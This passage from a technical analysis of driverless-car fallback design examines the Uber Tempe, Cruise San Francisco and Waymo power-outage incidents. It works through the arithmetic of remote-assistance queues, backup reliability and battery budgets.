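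A one-second delay removes any false alarm that disappears within that second, but it adds 20 m to the stopping distance at 20 m/s in every real emergency. Braking moderately during the check is a better compromise. On the Tempe road, full braking from 20 m/s takes 22 m if it starts at once and 42 m if the car first waits a second. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² during that second, it stops in 32 m, and the driver behind gets some warning.

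After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid an impact. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while the software was driving. Uber claimed that the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). The developers already knew what had gone wrong in Tempe, so this is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

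### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise (2024) released a technical review by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. The public version omits most details of the collision detector, but the sequence is clear:

| Time from contact | Event |
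|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The other car hits the pedestrian. |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. Braking after this moment can't prevent contact. |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer. |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h. |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | It stops for less than 0.1 s. |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her. |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop. |
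| 8.8 s | It comes to rest about 6 m from its first stop. |

Exponent concluded that the first contact may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably not have avoided it either. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

The car's response to a collision depended on what it had hit and which side of the car was struck. The software determined the side from the object's tracked position just before impact. At that moment the lidar detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car. It therefore treated the collision as a side impact and chose to stop in the outermost lane, a less severe response than the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

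The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the location and moved the car forward. If either the side of the impact or the edge of the lane had been recorded correctly, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

In Cruise's design, the safe state was a position away from moving traffic. To move there safely, the fallback had to confirm that nobody was under the car, but the software lost track of the pedestrian at the impact. A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs but didn't track them. The wheel-speed check that finally stopped the car was part of a system for detecting faults in the car itself.

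Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software used a deep learning model to predict how people and vehicles would move, but the planner didn't account for the possibility that the other car might hit the pedestrian. Learning may have made the poor tracking more likely, but a hand-written tracker would also have little information when only one leg is visible, and a wrong map would cause errors in any planner.

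The worst flaw was the rule that let the car move again based on an unreliable position estimate. A safer rule would reverse the burden of proof, as Certified Control does. After hitting anything other than a vehicle, the car would stay still until there was good evidence that nobody was underneath, which a remote assistant could get by checking the cameras, for example. In San Francisco the first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second, which was too short for anyone to check.

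### Fallbacks that have to keep driving

Pulling over is a reasonable fallback for many faults, and Cruise had a detailed fail-operational design for them. The Cruise review reproduces its scale of degraded states:

| State | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | A harmless hidden fault | Finishes its shift |
| DS2 | A tolerated fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns for repair |
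| DS3 | A fault that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Part of the main driving system | Uses a second driving system to slow down and steer out of places such as intersections |
| DS5 | All of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

A car that has lost more of its capabilities may have to stop in a worse place. A DS5 stop leaves the car in a live traffic lane, which is acceptable only if such failures are rare and other drivers can get past.

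A backup driving system has to work for only a short time, but it has to be ready when needed. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 hours and needs 20 seconds to pull the car over. The chance that it fails during those 20 seconds is about 1 in 1.8 million. If nobody tests it during a ten-hour shift, the chance that it has already failed when the main system fails averages about 1 in 2,000. Frequent self-tests therefore help much more than a slightly more reliable backup. The two systems also need separate power supplies and, ideally, different sensors.

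The scale ranks what the car can still do, and the Cruise car could still do everything after the collision. A second driving system would not have helped, because the danger came from the situation, which the scale doesn't cover.

### Hundreds of cars using the same fallback

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of intersections (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation before proceeding. A remote operator then gives advice without taking control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

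The design treated a stopped car as safe until staff answered its request. That is sensible for one car, which may block an intersection for only a few seconds. But during the power cut, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

The Voice of San Francisco reports from a March 2026 city hearing that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants and that just over 800 of its cars entered the area affected by the power outage. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages there, each lasting at least two minutes.

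A simple calculation shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose all 70 assistants are on duty and each request takes one minute, so they can answer 70 requests a minute. If each of 800 cars asks for help after an average of 20 minutes of driving, about 38 cars are standing at any moment, and each waits one minute. If the cars ask after 8 minutes instead, a queue forms. It grows until only 560 cars are still driving, because 560 cars produce exactly 70 requests a minute. The other 240 are standing, for nearly three and a half minutes each. The requests per minute of driving have risen two and a half times, but the number of standing cars has risen sixfold. (The rates are invented, and the calculation ignores chance variation.)

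In January 2026 Waymo told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of the March hearing by the county transportation authority, is more specific. At least three cars hindered emergency services, including one that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. (The summary also gives "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, which seems to be a count of stoppages.)

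Three obstructions in 1,593 stoppages is about one in 530. At one stoppage a day, there would be an obstruction every year and a half. Someone assessing the safety of a single car might reasonably accept that rate, but the power cut caused three obstructions in one day. Gridlock also makes each stoppage more harmful, because an ambulance has less room to get past.

Waymo's hotline for first responders, used to get stalled cars cleared, was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

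The fallback premise failed because the cars shared a limited number of assistants. Each car could get a quick answer as long as the others needed help at different times, but the power cut gave them all a reason to request it at once. Learned software may request confirmation more often if its confidence is low, but hand-written software with the same rule and the same number of assistants would have led to the same queue.

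Wang reports that Waymo can now tell its cars about a regional outage so that they cross dark intersections without contacting an assistant. This addresses the queue of requests by removing a check, and the motive resembles Uber's concern about false alarms. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so many of the requests may have seemed unnecessary. But even if none of those crossings caused a crash, the 95 percent upper bound on the crash rate would be about 1 in 2,300 crossings. Some of the cars also had an assistant's confirmation, so the figure is less relevant to cars that cross without one.

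### Two more stoppages in 2026

More than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, at the end of March 2026, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Early reports differ on the cause. The police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). *Baidus robotaxi lamslogs i Wuhan*, in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, gives network trouble as the reported cause and mentions at least one crash.

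If the network did fail, the cars' fallback for a lost connection may have been to stop in their lane. That could be acceptable on a quiet street, but on a fast road the fallback should take the car to an exit before stopping, using only onboard systems. Nothing published so far suggests that learning contributed, and a fleet with entirely hand-written software could also depend on one network.

San Francisco had another stoppage over the Fourth of July holiday when Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that idling in holiday gridlock had drained the batteries and that the blockages lasted for hours.

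A stationary driverless car still uses energy because its computers and sensors keep running, so waiting in traffic is a safe state only while the battery lasts. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* proposes a budget check that would suit this case.

Suppose a car needs 3 kWh to reach its depot and uses 3 kW while waiting. If the longest possible delay is two hours, the monitor must send the car back when 9 kWh remain. The rule is easy to program, but it depends on a reliable upper limit on how long a traffic jam can last.
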